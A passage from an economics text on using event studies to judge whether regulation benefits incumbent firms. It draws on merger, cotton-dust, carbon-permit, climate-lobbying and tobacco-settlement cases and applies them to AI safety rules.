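McAfee and Williams (1988), in *Can Event Studies Detect Anticompetitive Mergers?*, applied the test to a merger they already knew had raised prices. In 1979 Xidex, a microfilm maker, bought its competitor Kalvar for about $6 million and closed Kalvar's only plant within three months. The price of Kalvar's type of film rose by about 25% relative to a similar type, and Xidex earned an estimated $7.9 million in extra profit over the next two financial years. Rivals' shares should have risen on news of the merger and fallen when the US Federal Trade Commission challenged it. They generally moved the other way, though seldom by a statistically significant amount.

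The likely reason is that the rivals were too large for microfilm to matter to them. One of them, 3M, had revenue of $4.7 billion in 1978, when the whole industry sold $59.5 million of these films. Even if 3M had made all of those sales and raised every price by 25%, its revenue would have risen by only 0.3%. McAfee and Williams also found that only 15% of 293 rivals in Eckbo's study earned more than three quarters of their revenue in the target company's industry. Eckbo's result could therefore come from studying companies that had little at stake.

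The effect of AI rules is hard to isolate in the share prices of Alphabet and Microsoft, which also depend on advertising and office software. The test works better for a *pure-play company*, a listed company whose value comes mostly from one line of business. Effects on business customers are even harder to detect. If a bank spends 0.5% of its revenue on AI services, a 20% rise in the price of those services would increase its costs by only 0.1% of revenue, which is too little for an event study to detect in one company's daily returns.

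Another objection is that the pattern Eckbo found also fits mergers that harm competition. Schumann (1989), in *The Effects of FTC Antitrust Challenges on Rival Firms 1981-1987*, examined 37 challenged mergers and found similar averages to Eckbo's. On average, rivals gained about 1.1% over the three days around the merger announcement and showed no significant change at the challenge. But rivals with below-median market shares gained 3.3% over the 21 trading days around the challenge, although they showed no gain in the three-day window.

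Schumann's explanation was that investors take a challenge as a sign that the government will block deals between large companies, so buyers may turn to small ones. For example, the FTC moved in June 1986 to stop PepsiCo from buying Seven-Up and Coca-Cola from buying Dr Pepper. By the end of the year, investment groups led by Hicks & Haas had bought Dr Pepper, Seven-Up's domestic business and Squirt. Small rivals that nobody acquired within three years lost their gains within six months, as we would expect if investors had been hoping for takeovers. But buyers acquired 12 of the 48 small rivals and 11 of the 49 larger ones, so small companies were not noticeably more likely to be bought.

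An AI rule could have a similar effect. If a small developer can't afford to comply on its own, investors may expect an incumbent to buy it, and the developer's shares may rise. The minus for small rivals in the table would then become a plus, and a rule that raises rivals' costs would look like one that builds trust. A researcher can check for this by tracking which small companies find buyers over the next year and what happens to the shares of the rest.

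The results also depend on which companies are counted as rivals. Critics complained that some of the companies in the early studies did not compete in the markets where the government expected harm. Clougherty and Duso instead relied on experts to identify rivals, and found that these rivals generally gained when companies announced large mergers between competitors. Experts can't solve the problem of unlisted companies, which have no share price. Schumann had to drop eight mergers because all the identified rivals were private or non-profit organisations. Golubov notes the same limit for customers and suppliers. Many small AI developers are also private, so the table column that matters most for detecting an incumbent advantage may have the fewest prices.

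Share prices have also failed to reflect effects that appeared in product prices. Golubov describes a study by Kim and Singal of 14 airline mergers in the 1980s, which found that the merging airlines raised fares on the affected routes by about 10% and their rivals raised theirs by a similar amount. Yet Slovin, Sushka and Hudson found no abnormal returns in the shares of merging airlines' rivals. The test was more informative for drug company mergers. *Evaluating Mergers in the Presence of Dynamic Competition Using Impacts on Rivals*, by Filson, Olfati and Radoniqi, found that the more rivals' shares gained from a large merger, the less the merged company later spent on research relative to its size, which is consistent with weaker competition. A researcher can therefore conclude little when rivals' shares don't react, though a clear reaction is worth explaining.

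### Absolute and relative gains

Many studies of regulation compare large companies with small ones instead of testing whether the large ones gained. An incumbent has an *absolute gain* if its abnormal return is positive. It has a *relative gain* if its abnormal return is higher than that of small firms, which can happen even when both have lost money.

The $5 million compliance cost from the earlier example takes only 0.13% off the large firm's share price. The small firm earns $7.5 million a year, so the same cost takes 67% of its profit and roughly 67% of its value. The gap in the large firm's favour is almost 67 percentage points, but the rule has made the large firm's shareholders poorer and brought it no new customers. Any rule with a fixed cost will tend to produce a positive gap, so the gap can't be used to tell a plain cost from an incumbent advantage.

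The large firm's share price already reflects any profit investors expect its lighter burden to bring later, when its weakened competitors give up. If they expected more than $5 million a year in extra profit, its shares would have risen. If its shares do better than its competitors' but don't rise, investors, on balance, don't expect the advantage to cover the cost.

A relative test can also miss an advantage. If a liability shelter raises the value of large and small developers by 3% each, the gap is zero even though the incumbents gained.

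Researchers still use relative tests because they remove the effect of news that hits the whole industry. Suppose a rule raises an incumbent's share price by 1% and lowers a small rival's by 2%, but unrelated bad news takes 2% off every AI company's shares on the same day. The incumbent's shares then fall 1% and the rival's fall 4%. The three-point gap is correct, but the incumbent seems to have lost from the rule. To measure its absolute gain, the researcher needs to estimate what the industry's shares would have done without the rule.

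The market index is an imperfect benchmark for abnormal returns because it includes the largest technology companies. If the companies that a rule affects make up 30% of the index and the rule raises each of them by 2%, the index rises by 0.6%. For a share with a beta of 1, the measured abnormal return is then 1.4% instead of 2%. An index that leaves out the affected companies avoids this error. Because the error understates incumbents' gains, a positive gap between incumbents and smaller rivals is easier to find than an absolute gain for incumbents, but an absolute gain is much stronger evidence of an incumbent advantage.

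### From an advantage to a finding of capture

The clearest pattern would have two parts. When a safety law passes, incumbents' shares rise, say by 3%, while the shares of small developers and business customers fall. When a court strikes the law down, all three moves reverse. This would indicate that investors expected the law to move profits from small developers and customers to incumbents. It would not show whether the law makes AI safer, because share prices reflect a harm only if investors expect some company to pay for it. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients are harmed, but the developer's shares fall only if investors expect lawsuits, lost customers or new restrictions.

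A law that takes $1 billion off the value of small developers could have the same effect on AI share prices whether it prevents $10 billion of damage to hospitals or no damage at all. The small developers' losses may even be a sign that the law is working, if their products were the dangerous ones. Customers who pay higher prices may be paying for safety that benefits other people.

The result also doesn't establish capture, which requires that the industry's influence shaped the law against the public interest. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argue that researchers have often inferred capture too quickly. Many studies show that a rule matches what an industry wanted, but few rule out other reasons for the match. For example, the industry's interest and the public's may coincide, or officials may have represented the industry along with everyone else. An absolute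 gain in share prices doesn't rule out these explanations either.

The next source to check is lobbying records, which may show that a company asked for the provision that raised its value, and did so before the provision appeared in a draft. If the company spent money to stop the law, its gain is more likely to be luck or relief. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new rules to keep competitors out, and that the large ones have more often used existing rules to their advantage. If that is right, many incumbents will gain from rules they did not ask for.

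American agencies generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then issue a final version, so researchers can check whether the lobbying changed anything by comparing the two texts and seeing whose requests the agency adopted. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of similar length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information.

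An agency that mentions a company's comment has not necessarily followed it. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. They also cite work by Yackee and others, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Public comments don't cover private meetings or the drafting of bills in Congress, where a company may have more influence, so finding no sign of influence in the comments doesn't rule it out.

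Judging whether a rule goes against the public interest requires a standard. According to ProMarket, Carpenter has suggested the legislature's intent as one possible standard, because courts already check whether agencies follow it. This standard works for agency rules but not for laws, since an industry may have influenced the legislature itself. Moss and Carpenter treat capture as a matter of degree in the conclusion to the book that contains the chapter on measurement. An industry may have shaped a single clause of a law that otherwise serves the public well.

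The alternatives that officials rejected are often the best evidence of whether a rule reflects capture by incumbents. Suppose a legislature could have required safety tests at a government laboratory, free to small developers, but switched to making each developer pay a private auditor after incumbents asked for that. If experts thought the two options would prevent about the same amount of harm, the case for capture is fairly strong. If the government laboratory had no capacity to run the tests, the switch has an ordinary explanation. The incumbents' shares would have risen just as much in either case.

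## Did large firms gain from environmental and workplace safety rules?

Like AI safety rules, the American rules of the 1970s on pollution and factory safety made companies spend money to protect other people. Economists disagreed about one of them, a limit on cotton dust in textile mills. One study of share prices found that textile companies gained around the time the limit took effect, while another found that cotton companies lost almost a quarter of their value.

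### The cotton-dust dispute

Textile workers who breathe cotton dust for years can develop byssinosis, a lung disease. In December 1974, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) announced that it planned to set a standard (Dyer 1986, *The Cotton Dust Standard*). OSHA issued a stricter limit in 1978, which took effect in 1980. Textile manufacturers challenged the limit in court, but the Supreme Court upheld it in June 1981.

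Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argued that an environmental or workplace safety standard could raise rivals' costs enough to make some companies richer. Suppose a standard adds 6 cents a yard to old mills' costs and 2 cents to a modern mill's. If the old mills set the price of cloth, the price rises by 6 cents and the modern mill earns 4 cents more on every yard.

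To test this, they measured the monthly returns of 14 textile companies over twelve months, using 1980 as the event year. Abnormal returns were positive for companies that used cotton and for those that used man-made fibres. Good news for the textile industry in general would have produced the same pattern.

*The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) examined daily stock returns around seventeen events in the standard's development. No single event moved textile shares by a statistically significant amount. Together, the events suggested that investors expected the standard to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected, and the best estimate was a fall of about 23% in the market value of cotton companies. Spread evenly, that is about 1.4% per event, which is easy to miss when each event is tested separately. Larger cotton companies did no better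 than smaller ones.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different news. By 1980 investors had known about the plan for five years and the details for two, so share prices already included much of the expected cost. The remaining news may have been good, since Viscusi (1984), in *Cotton dust regulation*, found that compliance cost much less than people had expected. If cotton shares fell 23% while OSHA was writing the standard and then rose 5% as the true cost became clear, a study of 1980 share prices would find only the 5% gain, although shareholders were still about 19% worse off.

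Twelve months is also a very long event window. If the 14 companies' average abnormal return has a monthly standard deviation of 4%, only a gain of about 27% or more would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Hughes and colleagues had far less unrelated news to deal with, though they had to decide which seventeen events mattered.

The economists also disagreed about cloth prices. According to *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995), Hughes and colleagues argued that imports could expand easily, which kept American mills from raising prices much. In the example above, if foreign cloth holds the price rise to 1 cent, the modern mill loses 1 cent a yard instead of gaining 4. The old mills lose 5 cents, so the modern mill gains only relative to them.

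A third study, *Differences in Social‐Cost Disclosures* (1991), found that cotton textile companies' shares fell, after adjusting for risk, when the Supreme Court upheld the standard. The evidence therefore suggests that the companies lost value, though Hughes and colleagues could not rule out an effect close to zero.

Feroz and colleagues examined this question using company accounts from 1974 to 1991. They scored each year by how much revenue companies earned from their assets, equity and spending, allowing for competition from imports. Companies that survived the whole period scored higher after 1981, and large companies scored higher than small ones. The number of small textile-mill companies in their database fell 43%, from 81 to 46, while the number of large ones fell 24%, from 21 to 16. They concluded that the standard had pushed out inefficient companies and rewarded those that could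 afford modern machinery.

The study's numbers only weakly support this conclusion. For the surviving textile mills, more than half of the average score after 1981 comes from 1991 alone, a decade after the ruling, and five of the eleven years have negative scores. Among the clothing makers also covered, large and small companies disappeared at about the same rate. The number of textile-mill companies had already fallen from 102 to 87 by 1980. Because the study has no unaffected industry for comparison, it can't separate the standard's effect from everything else that happened to American textiles.

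Viscusi noticed that by 1984 the large companies seemed to have a vested interest in keeping the standard as it was, which may explain why people suspected them of gaining from it. Once a company has paid for new machinery and ventilation, repeal saves it little and spares any competitor that has not yet paid. A company can therefore lose money when a rule arrives and still defend it a few years later, so its later support is weak evidence that it gained.

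Maloney and McCormick's other case was copper smelting. In the early 1970s, American courts ruled that regulators had to keep air that was already cleaner than the national standards from getting significantly worse. This made it hard to build a new smelter in a place with clean air, while existing smelters could carry on. Maloney and McCormick concluded that the owners of existing smelters gained. The rule could help these incumbents without costing their current rivals more, because it kept future rivals out.

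### Did small plants lose out?

Few small businesses are publicly traded, but market shares can show whether rules hurt them. Pashigian's *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* compared the twenty American manufacturing industries that spent the most on pollution control with the twenty that spent the least. Pollution-control costs averaged 4.7% of value added (sales minus the cost of purchased materials) in the first group, which included copper, oil refining and paper.

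Small plants in the high-cost industries increased their market share from 25% in 1958 to 30% in 1972. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 and amended the water pollution law in 1972. By 1977, small plants' share was back at 25% in the high-cost industries but had risen in the low-cost industries. Pashigian controlled for energy prices, market growth and OSHA rules, and estimated that without environmental regulation small plants would have had about 32% of the market in 1977. OSHA rules had a smaller effect, and he could not say whether they made plants larger or smaller.

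One likely reason is that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set stricter limits for new plants than for existing ones. Pashigian suggested that this could discourage competitors from building plants and so let existing plants earn more. But he had no data on their profits, and he did not rule out that regulation had harmed large plants as well as small ones.

Bartel and Thomas examined profits in *Predation through Regulation* (1985, published as an article in 1987). They distinguished two ways a rule can favour some companies. Under a *compliance asymmetry*, all companies face the same rule, but some pay more per unit to meet it. Under an *enforcement asymmetry*, inspectors or the rule itself treat some companies more harshly. For instance, OSHA inspected small plants more often per worker in the mid-1970s, although this difference had mostly disappeared by 1978.

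Their data covered American manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. They estimated how wages and the return on assets varied with OSHA penalties and pollution-control costs, and whether these relationships depended on an industry's average plant size, its unionisation and its share of jobs in the North and Midwest. They concluded that large, unionised firms in the North and Midwest gained at the expense of small, non-union firms in the South and West.

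The profit figures don't fully support this conclusion for plant size. Size had a weak effect on profits, and the benefit of being larger stopped growing at about 205 workers per plant. With unionisation and location held at their averages, more regulation reduced profits at every plant size. Industries with mid-sized plants lost much less than those with the smallest plants, so their gain was only relative. Estimated profits rose only in the most unionised industries and in those most concentrated in the North and Midwest.

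Wages followed a different pattern. With unionisation and location at their averages, more regulation raised wages in industries with larger plants and lowered them in those with the smallest. Bartel and Thomas suggested that workers might have captured most of the extra income. If so, a study of share prices would miss part of what a rule transfers to an industry, because that part goes to workers. Bartel and Thomas gave more weight to the wage results, warning that their profit data were poor. Their data describe whole industries, so they can't show whether the large companies within an industry did better than the small ones.

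### Why cheaper permits hurt some polluters

Carbon markets provide better evidence that a rule can raise incumbents' profits. Under a *cap-and-trade* system, a government limits total emissions and issues permits for that amount. Companies must hand in a permit for each tonne they emit and can buy and sell permits. The European Union started such a market in 2005 and gave companies most of their permits free, roughly in proportion to their emissions.

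On 25 April 2006, the first national emissions figures began to leak, showing that there were more permits than traders had thought. The permit price fell from €28 a tonne to €14 by 28 April. *Profiting from Regulation* (Bushnell, Chong and Mansur, 2011) measured the abnormal returns of 552 European companies over the three trading days after the leak. The published version (2013) estimates that the annual value of all permits fell by €28 billion.

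Partial anticipation is much less of a problem for this event, because the permit price had been rising until the news came out. If the news had leaked earlier, the price would have fallen earlier.

The shares of heavy polluters fell when permits became cheaper, even though cheaper permits lower the cost of polluting. Oil and gas extraction companies lost 3.2% on average, makers of basic metals 3.1%, and electricity and gas companies 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for the whole sample. The shares of chemical companies, many of which sell outside Europe, did not move.

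Suppose a coal-fired power station emits one tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and a permit for that tonne costs €28. Even if the company got the permit free, using it means giving up the €28 it could have sold for, so the company won't generate electricity unless the price covers both its fuel and the €28. If coal stations set the market price, customers pay €28 more per megawatt-hour, and every producer receives the higher price.

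When the permit price changes by Δτ, each producer's profit per megawatt-hour changes by

Δτ × (*m* − *r* + *a*)

Here *m* is the emissions of the power station that sets the market price, *r* is the producer's own emissions and *a* is the number of free permits it receives, all per megawatt-hour. The formula assumes that producers pass the whole permit cost on to customers and that output stays the same. The table applies the formula to a €14 fall in the permit price. In the last row, the figures are per tonne of steel, and *m* is zero because competitors outside Europe set the price.

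| Producer | *m* | *r* | *a* | Change in profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear station | 1 | 0 | 0 | −€14.00 |
| Coal station, free permits for 90% of emissions | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −€12.60 |
| Coal station, no free permits | 1 | 1 | 0 | €0 |
| Steelmaker selling at the world price, free permits for 110% of emissions | 0 | 2 | 2.2 | −€2.80 |

Nuclear and hydroelectric companies should have lost the most, because they had been receiving the higher electricity price without paying for permits. Share price changes broadly fit this prediction. Fortum and British Energy, which generated much of their power without burning fossil fuels, lost 8.8% and 7.1%, while the coal-burning company Drax lost 1.9%. Shares in network operators, which don't sell electricity, hardly moved. The price of contracts for future electricity delivery in France and Germany fell by about 10% in the days after the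 leak, so customers had been paying for the permits.

Outside the power sector, most companies had more permits than they needed. Those with the most free permits relative to their market value did worst, losing about €27 for each extra tonne of free permits. A €14 fall in the permit price would cost a company €42 if it had one spare permit in each of three years, so the estimate is the right order of magnitude. But when Bushnell and colleagues directly tested the difference between each company's permits and its emissions, they found no effect. They thought investors probably didn't know how many spare permits each company had.

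Companies in carbon-intensive industries lost the most if they sold mainly within Europe, where their competitors faced the same permit price. Imports seem to have limited price rises in these industries, much as they did in textiles.

The study by Bushnell and colleagues relies on one three-day window, so the problem of event clustering applies in full. Over a 30-day window, the pattern was no longer statistically significant. As a check, they repeated the analysis for the spring of 2004, before the market existed, and found that some company characteristics were still linked to returns, although in a quite different pattern. They also cite Veith, Werner and Zimmermann, who followed electricity companies through the market's first phase and found that the shares of large regulated producers rose and fell with the carbon price, but those of clean producers outside the scheme did not respond.

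Even so, both studies found that regulated power companies benefited from expensive permits, and the mechanism is clear. The finding is also consistent with earlier simulations, several of which estimated that free permits for less than 20% of emissions would offset a carbon price's effect on profits in many industries. European companies received far more than that.

Free permits also avoid the problem that Stigler saw in cash subsidies, because governments that hand them out according to past emissions give them mainly to existing companies. The gains depended on whether a company owned the right power stations and had spare permits. Bushnell and colleagues did not test whether large companies gained more than small ones.

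### Linking lobbying to share prices

Investors expected a similar American scheme, the Waxman-Markey bill, to cost companies money. The House of Representatives passed the bill in June 2009. It would have cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. The Senate abandoned its version in July 2010.

Meng (2014), in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, could observe the probability that investors gave a rule, which most event studies have to guess. The betting site Intrade offered a contract that paid $1 if the United States adopted a cap-and-trade law by the end of 2010, so a price of 50 cents meant that bettors gave the law about a 50% chance. Meng related each company's abnormal returns to changes in this price, which corrects for partial anticipation and can estimate a law's effect even if it never passes. For example, if the odds drop from 40%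 to 30% and a company's shares rise 0.2% more than normal, the law's full effect on the company is −2%.

Meng estimated that the bill would have cut the value of listed American companies by about $150 billion, or roughly 1%, with the largest losses in carbon-intensive industries. Different ways of measuring normal returns gave estimates between $120 billion and $190 billion. An estimate using only the five days with the biggest political news was $160 billion, but with a wide margin of error.

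The estimate depends on a tiny betting market. Over its whole life, 143 people traded $190,000 worth of contracts, and one trader bought 38% of them. Meng found that the results did not change when the two largest traders were active or when trading was light.

Several differences could explain why investors expected losses from the American bill even though European companies had profited from expensive permits. The American cap would have covered 85% of emissions and tightened for four decades, and companies would have received only about 60% of the permits free. The bill also included measures such as a renewable energy requirement.

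Free permits helped in the American case too. The bill offered them to manufacturing industries that traded heavily with other countries and spent more than 5% of the value of their output on energy. Meng compared otherwise similar industries just above and just below the 5% line, and those above it did relatively better when the bill's chances improved.

*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) then connected the estimates to lobbying. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all recorded lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010 (Meng, *Political lobbying and climate policy*). American lobbying records show how much a company spent on a bill but don't reliably show whether it stood to gain or lose, so Meng and Rode inferred this from share prices rather than from what companies said about themselves.

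Meng and Rode found that the more a company stood to gain or lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill, the more it spent on lobbying. General Electric and Pacific Gas and Electric were among the highest-spending expected winners, and the expected losers included Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford (Gabbatiss 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*). The winners spent at least as much as the losers, but Meng and Rode estimated that the losers' money had more effect. Lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. An earlier estimate put the bill's global benefits at $467 billion, so the 13-point drop amounted to about $60 billion in expected climate damage.

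Of the published studies of regulation and share prices reviewed here, this one comes closest to a test of influence, but it includes no direct observation of lobbying changing a senator's vote. The 13 points come from a model that treats lobbying as a contest and assumes each company spends until another dollar would bring it less than a dollar in expected value. Under that assumption, the link between a company's stake and its spending can be used to infer how much the company thought a dollar could change the odds. If companies also lobbied out of habit or to please politicians, the calculation is off. Meng's 2014 version found lobbying equally effective for winners and losers, so the difference between them depends on how the analysis is set up.

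The design could also confuse cause and effect. Suppose a power company persuaded a committee to give it extra free permits before the betting market opened. Its shares would then rise with the bill's chances, and the method would classify the company as a natural winner that lobbied because it had a lot to gain, even though the gain came from its lobbying. To tell the two apart, researchers would need the dates of each company's requests and of the bill's drafts.

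*Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024) separates companies' spending on lobbying against climate action from their spending on lobbying for it. Shares in the companies that spent most on opposing climate policy rose when Waxman-Markey failed and fell when the government announced the Inflation Reduction Act, the climate and energy law of 2022. This agreement between lobbying and share prices makes it less likely that Meng and Rode's winners and losers are products of a thinly traded betting market.

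The influence Meng and Rode estimated mostly worked against regulation, as most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared it would in AI. The bill's estimated global benefits were about three times listed companies' expected losses, though neither figure includes the cost to American consumers. If the estimates are roughly right, blocking the bill fits the definition of capture better than anything in the cotton-dust case.

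### Where incumbents gained

The best evidence that companies gained from these rules comes from free permits. Share prices fell when the permits lost value, and in most industries the companies with the most to lose fell furthest. American industries that narrowly qualified for free permits also did better than those that narrowly missed out. Safety rules rarely give companies anything so valuable. An AI rule would come closest if it gave existing developers a limited number of licences that they could keep or sell.

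Restrictions on new entrants are the next most plausible source of gains, because the copper case and the change in plant sizes after 1972 both fit this explanation. But Pashigian's data can't show that the remaining plants earned more. A rule that required stricter tests for new AI models than for models already on sale would resemble the EPA's treatment of new plants.

Critics of AI rules mention uneven compliance costs more than any other feature, but the evidence of an absolute gain is weakest for this one. Uneven costs helped large or modern plants relative to others, but the better cotton-dust studies found losses or no effect, and in Bartel and Thomas's figures larger plants lost less but did not profit. Import competition mostly kept textile mills from raising prices to take advantage of their rivals' higher costs. Cheap open-weight models from abroad could limit American AI developers'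 prices in the same way, unless a rule also kept those models out.

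## Did tobacco regulation protect the largest cigarette makers?

When the cotton-dust rule raised American textile mills' costs, competition from imports kept the mills from raising prices much. Cigarette makers could raise prices far more freely. In *The Tobacco Deal*, Bulow and Klemperer (1998) put the combined market share of the four largest American companies at about 98% in 1997, and the usual estimate was that a 10% rise in the retail price would cut sales by only about 4%.

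The industry also suits event studies unusually well. There were few companies, investors could buy shares in all the large ones or their parents, and the main rules had clear dates. In the 1990s, however, the share prices also reflected other businesses, because Philip Morris owned Kraft and Miller Brewing, R.J. Reynolds (RJR) shared a parent with Nabisco, and Lorillard belonged to the conglomerate Loews. By 2009 all three cigarette businesses had separated from most of these other interests, and their shares were close to pure investments in tobacco.

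### The advertising ban of 1971

Congress banned cigarette commercials on American radio and television starting in January 1971. In *Finessing the Political System* (1988), Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin concluded from share prices that the ban had made the cigarette companies more valuable.

The usual explanation is that the companies' commercials mostly cancelled each other out. Suppose two companies evenly split a market that yields $1 billion a year in profit before advertising, and each spends $100 million on commercials. Each keeps $400 million. A company that stopped alone would save its $100 million but might lose so many smokers that it earned only $350 million, so neither stops. If a ban stops both, each earns $500 million.

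Later work partly supports this account. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising did not significantly affect total demand before or after the ban, but that it had made the industry more competitive before the ban. Companies also moved spending into print, so they kept only part of the saving.

When cigarette commercials went off the air, so did the anti-smoking messages that stations carrying them had been required to broadcast. According to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*, the messages had cut sales by nearly 7%. By 1970 the companies were willing to give up commercials if the messages also stopped. In Bulow and Klemperer's figures, cigarettes smoked per adult fell from 4,258 in 1965 to 3,985 in 1970, then rose to 4,122 in 1975. The political scientist Gideon Doron called the episode one of the neater examples of an industry using regulation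 for its own purposes.

Both of these gains go to every company that sells cigarettes. The ban probably also gave existing companies an advantage over newcomers, because new brands lost their quickest way of reaching smokers. Bulow and Klemperer list advertising restrictions and the industry's legal troubles among the main obstacles to large-scale entry. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers became more loyal to their brands after the ban, which helps established brands, but also more sensitive to price, which does not help them.

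Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, re-examined the ban's effect on share prices and got results that conflict with an earlier study's. The paper covers a rule's effect on both the company's value and the return that investors require. If a ban makes a company's profits steadier, its beta may fall, and a researcher who keeps using the old beta will miscalculate the company's normal return on every later day.

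The same bill also included concessions to the industry. The version approved by the Senate Commerce Committee barred states from regulating cigarettes and kept the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from acting on newspaper and magazine advertisements until mid-1972, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. Even a solid rise in cigarette makers' share prices on the day of a vote could therefore have come from these concessions.

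If the ban on television advertising protected anyone, it protected the established companies as a group and not the leader among them. RJR sold 31% of the industry's tobacco between 1950 and the late 1990s, and Philip Morris sold 23%. But by 1997 Philip Morris had 49% of the market and RJR had 25%, so the ban did not stop one established company from taking customers from the others.

### A settlement that worked like a tax

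In the mid-1990s American states began suing cigarette makers for the cost of treating sick smokers. The four largest companies agreed to a national deal on 20 June 1997, but it needed legislation. Senator John McCain's bill started from the deal and became much harsher, the companies turned against it, and the Senate blocked it in June 1998. On 23 November 1998 the companies and 46 states signed a smaller deal, the Master Settlement Agreement, which settled the states' claims for a reported $206 billion and left smokers free to sue.

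Only about $2.4 billion of this was a lump sum. The companies pay the rest according to how many cigarettes they currently sell, at a rate that Bulow and Klemperer expected to settle at about 35 cents a pack. A lump sum is a fixed cost, so it gives companies no reason to raise prices, but a payment on each pack works like a tax.

How much of a tax reaches customers depends on the number of companies and the shape of demand. For a market in which companies compete by choosing how much to sell, Bulow and Klemperer give

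share of the tax passed on = *N* ÷ (*N* − 1 + *s*)

where *N* is the number of companies and *s* is the slope of the industry's marginal revenue curve (the extra revenue from one more pack) divided by the slope of the demand curve. If demand is a straight line, *s* is 2, and four companies pass on 80% of the tax. With other demand curves they can pass on more than 100%.

Cigarette makers' profits depend heavily on how much of a per-pack payment they pass on to smokers through higher prices. In 1997 a pack sold for $1.90 and earned its maker 33 cents. With a payment of 35 cents a pack and the usual estimate of how demand responds to price, passing on 80% of the payment cuts the industry's profit by about 26%. Passing on all of it cuts profit by about 7%, and passing on 110% raises profit by nearly 2%.

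Cigarette prices rose by much more than the settlement payments. Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon (2004), in *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry*, calculated that the settlements, including earlier deals with four other states, cost 40 cents a pack in 1999, while the average price after coupons and promotions rose by 64 cents. Retailers may have kept some of that increase. Domestic sales fell from 452 billion cigarettes to 408 billion. Profits rose above their earlier trend, though their average for 1999–2002 was not significantly different from that for 1990–98.

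Bulow and Klemperer called the arrangement collusive. Normally, a company that raises its price can't be sure its competitors will follow. Here, all four companies faced the same new cost on the same day, with the states' approval.

A company that didn't sign the agreement would have had a 40-cent advantage per pack on a product that cost about 20 cents to make. The agreement dealt with this in two ways. Small companies that signed paid nothing on sales up to 125% of their 1997 level, but could still charge the new, higher market price. Companies that didn't sign had to pay a similar amount per pack into an escrow account, officially as security against future lawsuits. Bulow and Klemperer pointed out that these escrow payments would not be tax-deductible. A non-signer would therefore have to raise its price by about 55 cents to fund a 35-cent payment, leaving it 20 cents worse off than a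 company that signed. They thought the purpose was to bankrupt companies that refused to sign. States that didn't pass a law requiring the escrow payments risked losing their whole share of the settlement money.

### What share prices did in 1997 and 1998

*Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* (Dahiya and Yermack, 1999) measured three-day abnormal returns around the main news. Brooke Group owned Liggett, the fifth-largest cigarette maker, which had 1.3% of the market in 1997. The other column averages the returns for the owners of Philip Morris, RJR and Lorillard.

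| Date | News | Brooke Group | Three large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 1997 | Liggett settles with 22 states and agrees to hand over documents | +20.3% | −6.4% |
| 16 April 1997 | Press reports talks on an industry-wide deal | −5.1% | +4.3% |
| 20 June 1997 | Companies announce the national deal | −10.0% | −2.8% |
| 1 April 1998 | Senate committee approves the McCain bill | −6.0% | −7.1% |
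| 18 June 1998 | Senate shelves the bill | −11.8% | +1.9% |
| 20 November 1998 | Settlement with 46 states | +70.0% | +2.0% |

The large companies' gain of about $2.8 billion in November 1998 was not statistically significant. Investors had known about the talks for months, so this is probably only part of the settlement's effect. Sloan and colleagues found that the companies' shares surged on the day of the agreement but had fallen below their pre-agreement price by the next day. The companies lost value when the June 1997 deal was announced, but adding their gain in April, when the talks leaked, gives a small net rise of about $1 billion.

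Dahiya and Yermack subtracted the S&P 500's return from each share's return because Brooke Group's past returns gave unstable estimates of beta. They estimated each share's normal volatility from the 120 trading days before August 1995, before most of the settlement news. If tobacco shares had become more volatile by 1997, the tests overstate how unusual these days were.

### Relief from lawsuits or protection from rivals?

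The companies had good reason to want relief from lawsuits, regardless of any effect on their competitors. Bulow and Klemperer took RJR's total market value and debt in March 1997 and subtracted its stake in Nabisco and an estimate for its foreign cigarette business. That left about $1 billion for the domestic business, which earned $1.5 billion that year before settlement costs. Analysts thought that without the lawsuits, a reasonable valuation was roughly five times pre-tax profit, or over $7 billion.

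Stock reactions to two verdicts in early 1999 show how much lawsuits mattered to tobacco investors. Philip Morris fell 11% in two days after a California jury awarded one smoker $51.5 million in February, and almost 15% after an $81 million verdict in Oregon in March. RJR, Loews and Brooke Group fell too, but by less. Investors were evidently thinking about the cases that might follow. These drops were several times larger than the large companies' response to the 1998 settlement, which had not protected them from suits by individual smokers.

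The best evidence that the large companies also valued protection from rivals is what Philip Morris paid Liggett. Liggett could have argued that its earlier deals exempted it from escrow payments, and then undercut everyone else's prices. Philip Morris gave it $300 million to join the settlement, formally as part of a purchase of three brands. Bulow and Klemperer thought the brands were worth at most $84 million, which leaves at least $216 million that the brands don't explain. But Dahiya and Yermack report that the states refused to go ahead while Liggett could undermine the agreement, so some of the money may have bought an end to the states' lawsuits.

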